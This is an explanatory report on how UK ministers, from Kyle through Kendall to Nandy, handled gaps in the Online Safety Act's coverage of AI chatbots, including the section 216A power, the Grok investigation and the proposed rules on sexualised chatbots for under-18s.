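# UK ministers' positions on extending the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots

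## The Online Safety Act and the chatbots it leaves out

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the UK law that requires certain online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Parliament wrote it mainly with social media and search engines in mind, and it covers some AI chatbots but not others. A chatbot here means a program that converses with its user, now almost always using a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text). Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends less on the model than on the service around it, such as whether users can share its answers with each other. Successive ministers have had to decide what, if anything, to do about the chatbots it doesn't cover. Since April 2026, section 216A of the Act has let them extend it to AI services through regulations, which are detailed laws that ministers make under powers granted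 by Parliament.

### What the Act requires

The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023 and is coming into force in stages. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) puts full implementation at mid-2027.

The Online Safety Act applies to three kinds of service. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let users encounter content that other users generated, uploaded or shared. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio. A service that fits more than one description has the duties of each, according to *Overview of regulated services* by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the Act.

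The Act can apply to companies based outside the UK. A user-to-user or search service has the necessary link with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or can be used in the UK and presents a material risk of significant harm to people there. An American company's chatbot may still fall outside the Act if its design does not make it a user-to-user or search service.

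The Act places the most extensive duties on user-to-user and search services. The illegal content duties, in force since March 2025, require them to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce that risk and remove such content when it appears. They must also take proactive steps against priority offences, a list of crimes that includes terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also keep certain legal material away from them, such as content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Pornography publishers need only run age checks that are "highly effective" at keeping children out.

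Ofcom writes codes of practice that list measures companies can take to comply with the Act. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, put one new code and amendments to four existing ones before Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), a written statement of 16 November. The new code covers technology that proactively looks for illegal content. It applies to user-to-user services, so it does not cover chatbots that fall outside that category.

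SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, a report from a society for technology lawyers, gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other firms to withdraw their services from an offender, or to order broadband providers to block it. In an update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom called the legal bar for blocking high and said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression. Before it can impose a fine, Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply, which typically takes months. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, goes further for intimate images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that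 disobeying a final Ofcom decision about such images becomes a criminal offence.

### The test for a chatbot

None of this applies to a chatbot unless the service falls into one of the three categories. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) reduces the matter to three questions:

- Can users share content with each other?
- Does the chatbot search more than one website or database when it answers?
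- Can it produce pornographic content?

A chatbot is outside the Act only if all three answers are no. The user-to-user test can be easy to meet. Under section 3, a service qualifies if it has a function for sharing, even if nobody uses that function, and the proportion of shared content makes no difference.

Even when a company has duties under the Act, much of its chatbot's output may not be covered. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with others on the service.

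xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X. In early January 2026 Ofcom learned of reports that people were using it to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. X is a user-to-user service, and the Act treats AI-generated images that users share there like any others. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. xAI also offers Grok as a separate service, but Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, only whether the service had proper age checks for pornography. SCL reported that Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, had already acknowledged that the Act misses some chatbots.

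Even on a social network, a chatbot's output is not user-generated content when the network runs the chatbot itself, according to *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor. The network may have to include the chatbot in its risk assessment but have no duty to act on what the chatbot tells a user in private. If the user then posts the answer for others to see, the ordinary duties apply to the post.

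An AI assistant that searches the live web counts as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives the example of a tool that answers a user's health question with live results from health advice sites and patient forums. The Act does not cover an assistant that answers only from its own model, assuming it has no sharing function and produces no pornography.

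Lawyers are less sure how much this covers. Winston Taylor asks whether a chatbot that sends its queries to another company's search engine provides a search service or only uses one. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, argues that the duties cover at most the material a chatbot finds on the web, not what the model writes. Rei-Anderson doubts they cover even that, because the Act defines search results as a response to a request "made by the user", and here the chatbot does the searching. Winston Taylor reads the same definition more broadly, since nothing in it limits search results to copies of other people's pages. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all search the web, so the Act probably covers them as services, but it is unclear how much of what they tell people is covered.

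A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or fictional character in continuing conversation. Some apps, including Character.AI, let users build these characters and share them with others. Ofcom wrote its 2024 letter after the death of an American teenager who had developed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of one platform had created chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. Ofcom took the view that an app with a shared library of characters is a user-to-user service, and that anything a user-made character produces is user-generated content.

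Rei-Anderson accepts that the Act covers such services but questions Ofcom's view of the content. For the illegal content duties, user-generated content must be something another user may encounter, which excludes a private chat between one person and a character. The Act's wording seems to support this objection. If it is right, Ofcom's powers cover the character library but not the conversation, where a vulnerable user would come to harm.

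A chatbot app without a shared library falls outside the user-to-user category. The usual example is Replika, which gives each user an AI companion and no contact with other users. The law firm Winston Taylor compares it to a game in which players never meet. *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025), from the law firm CMS, more cautiously says that such apps may be outside the law. Ofcom can still regulate some companion apps. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over the companion service Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. A private companion app must also check ages if it can generate pornographic pictures, but not if it writes only sexual text, because the pornography duties concern images, video and audio.

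A **standalone chatbot** answers only from its own model, does not search the live web and does not let users share content with each other. If it also cannot produce pornography, it has no duties under the Act, whatever it tells people. None of Ofcom's three questions concerns the age of the users or the danger of the answers, so the Act does not cover such a chatbot even if it is popular with twelve-year-olds, but does cover an office assistant that is open to the public and searches the web. Adding a group chat, in which several people talk to the chatbot together, would make a standalone chatbot a user-to-user service, though its maker could reverse that by switching the feature off.

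### Illegal content and legal harm

People arguing about the gap often merge two questions. The first is whether chatbot companies should have duties about illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The second is what to do about legal conversations that harm someone, such as those in which a teenager becomes emotionally dependent on a companion chatbot.

The criminal law already applies to people who use chatbots to produce illegal content. Possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if it is not a photograph, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. But the Online Safety Act does not require the company behind a standalone chatbot to assess and reduce the risk that it will generate such material. The Crime and Policing Act partly fills this gap with new offences that companies can commit,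 but Osborne Clarke describes these as aimed at generators of abuse images and "nudification" tools, which is much narrower than a general duty on chatbot makers.

Text is also difficult to classify because many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and a company deciding whether content is illegal has to consider that intention. Winston Taylor points out that content from a bot can amount to an offence under the Act, but the Act does not specify whether the intention that counts is the user's, the provider's or (improbably) the bot's. If nobody's intention counts, some very nasty messages might not meet the definition of illegal content.

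Harm that involves nothing illegal is harder to fit into the Act. The child safety duties cover some legal material, but they work by identifying harmful content, and emotional dependence may involve none. According to CMS, Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, addressed the subject in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions. Children of the Digital Age, an online safety education group, draws on that paper in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) to describe a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. No single reply contains anything prohibited, but the child might come to rely on the chatbot and stop talking to those friends. Researchers have yet to establish how often this happens or what the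 consequences are.

Rei-Anderson traces the mismatch to the Act's purpose, which is to limit the spread of bad content. A user-to-user service has to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, but a private chat with a bot does not spread. On this view, adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would achieve little without different duties. It could also do damage if companies felt obliged to monitor private conversations, or if sites that host thousands of downloadable models had to assess each one. The privacy warning is fair, but it is more relevant to how ministers design the duties than to whether they impose any.

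According to Winston Taylor, the section 216A power covers illegal AI output and the use of AI tools to commit or assist priority offences. A minister could therefore use it fully without addressing emotional dependence. To address that, ministers would need something else, such as the power to restrict children's access to online services, which became law on the same day.

### How many people use chatbots

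Most British children now use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that about two thirds of adults do too. The survey of children covered 2,004 people aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17, and 64% for adults.

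Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day, 53% used them for schoolwork, and 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. If the 81% figure covers ages 8 to 17, that 9% is around 7% of all online children in that age range, which is still a large number of children across the country. The percentages do not separate chatbots covered by the Act from those outside it, and using a chatbot for company is not in itself evidence of harm.

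### The ministers responsible

Peter Kyle was Technology Secretary and headed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until Kendall replaced him in the September 2025 reshuffle (Mann, 2025, *Murray named new DCMS/DSIT Minister*). Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 after Keir Starmer resigned, and closed DSIT, according to Bristol Creative Industries' *Andy Burnham's new Cabinet* (2026). The government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) shows that Kendall and Kyle both left the government that month.

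DSIT's work was divided among three departments. According to the government's fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*, online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Lisa Nandy, already Culture Secretary, took charge of the enlarged DCMS. The Privy Council (2026) recorded her affirmation in the new office on 21 July.

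Kanishka Narayan had been the junior DSIT minister for both AI and online safety. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that he kept AI and moved to the Cabinet Office. Online safety went to Murray. Chatbots involve both subjects, which are now split between ministers in different departments.

| Minister | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Technology Secretary, DSIT | July 2024 to September 2025 |
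| Liz Kendall | Technology Secretary, DSIT | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister for AI and online safety, DSIT | 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI, Cabinet Office and BIST | Since July 2026 |
| Lisa Nandy | Secretary of State, DCMS (including online safety) | Since July 2026 |
| Ian Murray | Minister of State, DCMS (creative industries, media and online safety) | Since July 2026 |

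## What ministers have said in Parliament, speeches and interviews

In January 2025, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the BBC that the Online Safety Act was a "very uneven, unsatisfactory legislative settlement" that he had inherited, according to Silicon UK's *Technology Secretary Calls Online Safety Act ‘Unsatisfactory’*. He did not criticise the Act for leaving out chatbots. The interview came after Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly took her own life at 14 after seeing harmful content online, wrote to the prime minister to ask for a duty of care on online companies. Kyle said he was "very open-minded" about changing the law, but also that the Act contained "very good powers" that the government would use. Unnamed sources told the BBC that ministers had no plans to repeal the Act or pass a new one.

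He made similar statements in the Commons. In October 2024 he told MPs that "everything is on the table" for keeping children safe. In May 2025 he said he was looking at how to strengthen the rules and had commissioned research into how the products young people use affect them. Both answers appear in *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), a selection of exchanges on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes debates. He took a similar line when he apologised to children in July 2025, the month age checks under the Act took effect. All of these remarks were about online safety in general, and most were about social media.

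Kyle's record on chatbots in particular is thin, and that selection of his answers doesn't mention them. He came closest on 26 March 2025, in an exchange that Parallel Parliament also reproduces. Sarah Owen, who chairs the Women and Equalities Committee, asked whether he would act against the companies behind AI apps that advertise to teenagers that they can make fake intimate videos of real people. Kyle replied that the government would make it a crime to create such deepfakes by amending the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Such an offence applies to the person who makes the video, and he did not say whether the Online Safety Act should cover the service used to make it.

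### From a review to a promise

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. In the Commons on 12 November, Bob Blackman, whom Parallel Parliament names as the questioner, said that chatbots were prompting young people to kill themselves and to self-harm, and asked what ministers could do to have them taken down. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI and online safety, replied that the Act covered some chatbots, namely those with live search or user-to-user features. He said that Kendall had commissioned work to see whether there were gaps and that the government would take "robust action" if there were, but he did not specify what action.

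Two other MPs pressed Narayan, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said her committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom about whether the Act covered generative AI at all. Narayan promised to report the review's findings to the House. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson pointed out that Ofcom's categories left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the worst harm occurs, and Narayan agreed to work with Ofcom on classification.

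In November the government committed to finishing a review and publishing the result, but it still described gaps in the Act's coverage as a possibility. That was rather cautious, since Ofcom's open letter had explained a year earlier which chatbots the Act covers, and readers could infer from it which ones it does not.

Kendall answered three weeks later, on 3 December, when she appeared before Onwurah's committee. According to the official transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Emily Darlington had asked about the transparency of social media algorithms, and Kendall brought up chatbots herself because Onwurah had raised them the month before. Kendall said officials had looked at whether the Act covered all chatbots and concluded that it did not, and she was now looking at how to cover the others. "If that requires legislation, then that is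 what we will do," she said.

Kendall committed to filling the gap, and her "if" concerned only whether she would need a new law to do it. Later in the session, Lauren Sullivan asked whether there would be another Online Safety Act. Kendall replied that the existing Act would not be fully in force until autumn 2027 and that the government had to use it first, but repeated that she would act on chatbots. When Onwurah asked for a yes or no on an AI Bill, Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one all-encompassing Bill, which Onwurah took as a no.

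Kendall told the committee at the start that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's, but on chatbots she went further than his general promises to keep the law under review.

She also told the committee in December that she would ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of the chatbots that the Act already covered. UKTN's *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from AI chatbots* reports that she called on Ofcom the same month to take "immediate action" with its existing powers, and said it had her backing to explain what enforcement companies would face. Tougher enforcement could make a difference on a companion app with a shared library of characters, but not on a standalone chatbot, which falls outside the Act and so outside Ofcom's existing powers.

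Narayan asked lawmakers that December to point out any gaps they saw in the Act's treatment of chatbots, according to MLex's *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*. The request didn't commit the government to anything, but it suggests that ministers weren't sure their officials had found every gap.

### The Grok row

Kendall spoke in the Commons about the scandal over sexual deepfakes made with Grok on 12 January 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation into X. Onwurah told her that the last government had "fudged" the Act and left out generative AI, and asked her to accept the committee's recommendations and plug the gaps. Kendall replied that her officials had said there were gaps and that she wanted to plug them, "including by legislating, if that is necessary" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026).

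She was no firmer here than in December and, if anything, a little more defensive, arguing that the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the coming Crime and Policing Bill together gave the government "quite a comprehensive suite of powers". She added that generative AI was developing quickly and that she would take further action if she needed to.

Eight days later, during a statement on children's use of phones and social media, Stella Creasy asked Kendall what Ofcom could do now about AI chatbots. Kendall replied that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts with only one person and has no live search or content shared between users (Parallel Parliament, *Mobile Phones and Social Media*, 2026). She said she was "considering how we fill those gaps". The government still had no Bill or date, and had not chosen a method.

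The Act already applied to the images people shared on X, and the gap concerned only the separate Grok service. The row was therefore only a partial example of the problem Kendall was describing, and MPs who cited Grok as proof that the Act left chatbots out were only partly right.

### The February announcement

On 16 February 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a set of online safety measures to an audience of parents and young people. In *PM*, its press release for the event, the UK government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties" and said those that refused would face the consequences of breaking the law. This was a stronger commitment than Kendall had made in January, as it applied to every provider and dropped the words "if necessary".

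In a note to editors at the end of the release, the government said that its planned change to the Crime and Policing Bill would "allow the government to require" action against illegal content from chatbots outside the Act. This would give ministers a power, and standalone chatbots would still have no duties until ministers decided to use it. The top of the release had given the impression that the change itself would impose a duty.

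The promise also covered only illegal content. For legal harms, such as a teenager's emotional dependence on a companion chatbot, the government offered a consultation, due to start in March, that would consider restricting children's use of chatbots. In his quoted remarks, Starmer spoke of closing "loopholes" and did not mention chatbots, but Kendall said the government would tighten the rules on them.

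Rei-Anderson attributes the announcement to the Grok scandal. The release partly supports this, since both Starmer and Kendall mentioned Grok in it. But a month before the scandal, Kendall had told a committee that she would cover the chatbots the Act left out. The scandal probably explains the announcement's timing and tone better than it explains the policy.

Campaigners welcomed the plan and immediately asked for more. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, had sent the government a policy brief the week before, warning that some chatbots were unregulated. It was worried about people using chatbots for mental health support because of long NHS waits, and about chatbots that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it. The charity called the announcement a positive first step, but said it would have the necessary impact only if Ofcom was ready to act urgently. Illegal content duties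 would cover some of these harms, because the government had recently made encouraging self-harm a priority offence, but they would do much less about chatbots that give depressed people bad advice, which is usually legal.

Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation charity, called the measures a "downpayment" and urged Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act. Chris Sherwood of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the promise to act quickly, but said more about age limits and addictive design than about chatbots. Both comments appeared in the government's own press release, where harsh criticism would be unlikely. The Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza, separately said she was pleased that Starmer had listened to her concerns, and listed chatbots first among the loopholes Starmer was working to close.

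### Claims about laws already made

The Crime and Policing Act gave ministers the section 216A power at the end of April 2026. On 20 May, an MP urged Kendall to move faster on comprehensive reform. She described the power as something stronger, replying that she had "already made it a requirement in law" for chatbots to protect users from illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

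Kendall's statement was wrong, or at best very imprecise. Chatbots that count as search or user-to-user services had been under such a requirement since March 2025, before she took the job. For other chatbots, Parliament had only given ministers the power to create one through regulations, which did not itself place new duties on companies. Kendall may have meant that the government had settled the matter in principle.

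That summer Kendall again spoke as though a planned measure were already law. In June she announced a ban on social media for under-16s and a plan to keep sexualised chatbots away from under-18s. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, she told MPs that she had asked Ofcom for a clear enforcement strategy and a yearly report to Parliament on its progress. By 1 July she was telling the Commons, according to the Westminster Brief transcript, that "we have banned sexualised companion chatbots", along with the features that let general chatbots behave in the same way. She evidently meant that she had announced a ban, because a week later, when a committee asked whether she might one day lift the social media ban from the same package, she objected that the government had not "even legislated for it".

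In the 1 July session, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for a guarantee of an announcement on AI and online safety that month, despite the change of prime minister then under way. Kendall said she would return to the House with a further statement, including on chatbots, but did not give a date.

Kendall appeared before Onwurah's committee for the second time on 8 July. Darlington asked how legislation could keep up with technology and mentioned the idea of a standing committee. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Kendall called the process of making law in this area "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow". She said the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. She gave chatbots as an example of technology the law had not kept up with, since they "were not really around" when the debate over the Act began.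 She then pointed out that MPs vote every year on a Finance Bill, which sets taxes.

The comparison implies a yearly online safety Bill, which would suit a technology that changes between one Parliament and the next. It would also give MPs a regular chance to ask why ministers had left a gap open. But Kendall did not present it as government policy. She said she was speaking with her "parliamentary hat" on, not as head of her department, and that Parliament should discuss the options. She added that faster law-making must not give the government "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change Acts of Parliament through regulations, to do things that MPs could not scrutinise. The warning was slightly odd because she had just obtained section 216A, a power to extend an Act through regulations.

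In the same session, Allison Gardner raised a letter about new Ofcom measures for handling crises online, which Kendall had sent the committee after recent unrest in Belfast. As Gardner summarised it, the measures would apply to generative AI only where it met the definition of a user-to-user service. Kendall did not dispute this and said she was doing the best she could "within the current legislation".

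### Nandy and Narayan in autumn 2026

Kendall left the government later in July, and Lisa Nandy took over online safety. Nandy's statement to the Commons on 8 September about protecting children online dealt with nude images and did not mention chatbots. She said that Apple and Google had offered useful changes to their operating systems but not enough, and committed the government to a law requiring major platforms to build protections for children into phones and tablets (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that officials had been told to start drafting the Bill, that Nandy gave no timetable, and that the under-16 social media ban was on track for spring 2027.

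In the statement, Nandy said the government would require apps with child users to stop those children from accessing or sharing nudity. Depending on how ministers write the rule, it could cover chatbot apps that produce pictures, though she didn't say so. It would not cover text conversations.

Her statement on the government's next steps for children online included neither the February promise on illegal content nor the further steps on chatbots that Kendall had mentioned in July. The omission does not amount to a change of policy. She was speaking about a three-month deadline that the government had set phone companies in June, and may have left out other subjects for that reason.

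Narayan gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026. He was no longer responsible for the Act, so a commitment to use the section 216A power would more naturally come from Nandy or her deputy, Ian Murray.

### How far a spoken promise goes

Ministers' spoken statements are good evidence of what the government knew. Kendall told a committee on 3 December 2025 that the Act left some chatbots out, so the government could no longer claim to be unsure about this. Such statements are a poor guide to the law, as her claim of 20 May shows, and after a change of minister, nobody who made them may still be in office.

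On 1 July, with Andy Burnham about to become prime minister, the shadow minister Ben Spencer asked whether Kendall's work on the social media ban would be lost. Kendall said she had spoken to Burnham about it. By the end of the month, she and Starmer had both left government. In February they had promised to bring every chatbot provider under the illegal content duties. Nandy inherited the power they had obtained, but their statements did not oblige her to use it.

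## Written answers, replies to committees and consultation papers

In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to pass a law covering generative AI. The government refused in writing that October. Less than seven weeks later, Kendall told the same committee that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots.

### The committee's recommendation and the reply

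The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) mainly covers false information on social media, because the committee began its inquiry after the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. It also has a chapter on generative AI. The committee complained that the Act regulates particular technologies and kinds of content rather than outcomes, and does not list AI platforms among the services it treats as high-risk.

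The committee also objected that Ofcom and the government gave different accounts of the law. Ofcom told it that the legal position on chatbots "is not entirely clear or it is complex". Baroness Jones, the minister who gave evidence, said the Act "does cover generative AI" because it was technology-neutral. The committee called this "contradiction and confusion", though the two sides were closer than that suggests. Witnesses from both Ofcom and DSIT had explained that an AI service has duties if its features match one of the Act's categories. Jones's answer, however, did not mention that some services match none of them.

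The committee recommended a law to bring generative AI platforms into line with other high-risk services. Their providers would have to:

- assess the risks of different prompts and outputs, and send the results to Ofcom
- explain to Ofcom how the model handles sensitive topics and what stops it producing illegal content or content harmful to children
- let users complain and flag bad answers
- keep inappropriate or harmful outputs away from children

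It also wanted providers to open their training data and safety mechanisms to independent researchers, and to label AI-generated media with watermarks that nobody can remove. This goes well beyond the illegal content duties that Starmer and Kendall promised in February 2026, since much harmful or misleading content is legal.

The government's reply appeared on 17 October 2025 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *3rd Special Report* (2025). Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the government agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but refused to legislate on generative AI because, it said, the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. Another law firm's note, Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, adds that the government pointed instead to the work of Ofcom and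 the AI Security Institute. The government promised only to keep the question of how online advertising rewards harmful content "under review".

Onwurah said the committee was "not convinced" by the argument that the Act already covered generative AI, PoliticsHome reported in *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*. She asked why the government and Ofcom had agreed with most of the committee's conclusions but not accepted its recommendations. One likely reason is that a department can agree with a conclusion without committing to do anything about it.

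Kendall's evidence in December confirmed that Onwurah was right on the narrow point about coverage. The committee tried again in May 2026, urging ministers to revisit its report and legislate in the new parliamentary session. Ministers had the section 216A power over illegal content by then, but the committee had also asked for protection against legal material.

### How the standard answer changed

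Departments tend to reuse the wording of their written answers to MPs and peers, so a new phrase can mark a new position. On 11 November 2025, Narayan answered a question about misinformation from large language models. He kept to the argument made in October, writing that the Act "already provides protections" against some AI-generated material, according to Parallel Parliament.

A member of the Lords asked how the Act applied to a conversation with a chatbot that had not searched online. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for DSIT on 25 November (answer HL11762, in Parallel Parliament's *Internet*, 2025). She wrote that the Act regulated chatbots that let users share content with one another and those that searched live websites. She added that Kendall had asked the department to see "what gaps there are if any".

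Lloyd did not say how the Act treated chatbots with neither feature, which was the point of the question. She said the Act covered more than 100,000 services, including many with chatbots, but this did not answer it. Eight days after the "if any" wording was used, Kendall told the committee that there were gaps.

DSIT's answer of 5 June 2026, number 3686, acknowledged that the Act did not cover every AI chatbot, a point Lloyd's answer had avoided. In UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026), the department wrote that the Act required "some AI chatbots" to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It said the government was using its new powers "to bring unregulated AI chatbots into scope" of the illegal content duties.

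An MP had tabled that question on 20 May, the same day Kendall wrongly told the Commons that the power was a duty already in force. The written answer was more accurate, but the word "using" overstated how far the work had progressed. In July, DSIT was still promising to close the gap.

In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the full response to a consultation on children's online lives, DSIT wrote that the Act already covered most of the chatbots children use most, but not some others "because of the way they function". It said the government had committed to making all chatbots act on illegal content and had taken powers to do so, and promised to "act swiftly to ensure that this loophole is closed".

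The claim about the most-used chatbots is plausible, since they search the web. It has little relevance to companion apps with fewer users, and it does not address lawyers' disagreement over whether the Act's duties cover the text a chatbot generates or only the material it finds.

### What the consultation asked

The consultation ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a release of response totals. It is best known for the question of whether to ban social media for under-16s, but DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) explains that it also covered possible age restrictions on chatbots. Respondents gave their views on a minimum age, restrictions on particular functions and which functions were riskiest.

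DSIT reported the results in June in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), which shares its title with the July response. DSIT counted 116,211 people, including more than 54,000 parents and 14,000 children, as well as 600 organisations. The total combines responses to three questionnaires and nationally representative polls. Most of the percentages about chatbots come from the questionnaires, whose respondents chose to take part, so they are a weak guide to national opinion.

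In the parents' questionnaire, 95% of respondents wanted restrictions on what chatbots can do. So did 74% of the young people, whom DSIT describes in one place as aged 16 to 21 and in another as "children". More than 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire raised explicit content and sexual discussions. Parents and children ranked finding information and getting support for learning as the two greatest benefits of chatbots, which helps explain why DSIT decided against a minimum age for all chatbots.

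Some groups asked for "risk-based duties on AI chatbots" under the Online Safety Act, which would be closer to the committee's recommendation. In June, DSIT listed this among the concerns it would return to "in the future". The section on chatbots it published in July announced no such duties.

### The plan for sexualised chatbots

The progress statement of 15 June set out two rules. Companies would have to keep under-18s off chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide users with sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

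These rules address harm to children from legal content. An explicit conversation with a chatbot is usually legal, so the illegal content duties would do little to stop a 14-year-old from having one. The Act's pornography duties don't cover it either if the chatbot writes only text. The June plan would fill that gap, since DSIT included text in its description of what these apps generate. But the plan would not address adults who use a standalone chatbot to produce illegal material.

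Ministers and officials described the plan in several ways, and the differences could matter a lot to companies. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports that Kendall said the UK would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play, and make other chat apps restrict "intimate functionalities". The rule in the department's progress statement mentions sexual relationships but not romantic ones. An app that offers a virtual boyfriend without explicit content would seem to fall under Kendall's description but not the department's.

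"Primary purpose" is also hard to determine. A company could market its app as a friend or a confidence coach while many of its users have sexual conversations with it. The second rule partly addresses this, because such an app would still have to lock its sexual features, but children could keep using the rest, including whatever made them attached to it.

The second rule depends on what counts as a feature. Kendall's foreword to the progress statement refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", while the chapter on chatbots omits "specifically designed". The same chapter cites research that found grooming-like behaviour on general-purpose services, which may not be built for explicit content. If a user steers a chatbot into sexual role-play, the company has no feature to switch off and would have to make the model refuse unless the user had proved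 their age. The chapter's wording might require this, but the foreword's probably would not.

Companies would also need to know who is under 18. The progress statement describes three methods: checking a document such as a passport, estimating age from a face, and inferring it from behaviour or other data. It accepts that more adults will have to prove their age, and that children in Australia have found some platforms' checks easy to bypass. DSIT asked Ofcom to report by October on reliable ways to check that someone is over 16, which the social media ban needs. The chatbot rules use an age limit of 18, which pornography sites already have to check for.

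In July, DSIT cited a survey by Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, in which 32% of children admitted getting round an age check. The most common method was giving a fake birth date, which works only on sites that don't check the date a user enters. Borrowing someone else's account, which 9% had done, would be harder to stop. DSIT decided not to ban or age-restrict VPNs, tools that can make a user appear to be in another country, partly because children mostly use them for privacy and security.

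### What the July response added

The June plan left out emotional dependence, the harm that Kendall had said especially worried her. In the consultation, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. DSIT replied in July that chatbots would have to give all under-18s regular breaks. It planned to settle the length and frequency of the breaks with experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner.

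This remedy is fairly mild, because a break interrupts a long session but doesn't change a character designed to seem like a devoted friend, and the child can return to it afterwards. DSIT may have been cautious because the research is thin. The June statement called the evidence on children's development and critical thinking "currently inconclusive". It also identified some benefits of human-like chatbots, such as helping children practise a foreign language.

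On mental health advice, DSIT promised "stronger action" but did not commit to a specific measure. It said it would consider all options, including banning children from certain chatbots if other safeguards were not enough. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can already act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. It is less clear who would deal with a general assistant that makes no such claim but gives a depressed teenager bad advice, and DSIT did not say in its response.

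### Dates, definitions and room to retreat

The documents describe what the government had done more carefully than the speeches do. The progress statement said only that the government intended to keep children off sexualised chatbots, but by 1 July Kendall was describing them as already banned. Before any ban could take effect, ministers had to write regulations and get both Houses of Parliament to approve them under the affirmative procedure.

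In June, DSIT said it intended to put the first regulations, on the social media ban, before Parliament by the end of 2026, with the ban in effect in spring 2027. Further regulations would follow within 12 months of the June statement. The July response instead promised them within a year of its own publication. The chatbot rules appear to belong to this second batch, so ministers could present them as late as July 2027 and still meet the new deadline. Neither document states when they would take effect.

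The promise on illegal content is even vaguer. It rests on a different power, section 216A, and the July section on chatbots gives no timing for it except "swiftly". The government has told Parliament in writing that there was a loophole, so it would find it difficult to return to saying that the Act already covered generative AI, but it could much more easily let the work slow down.

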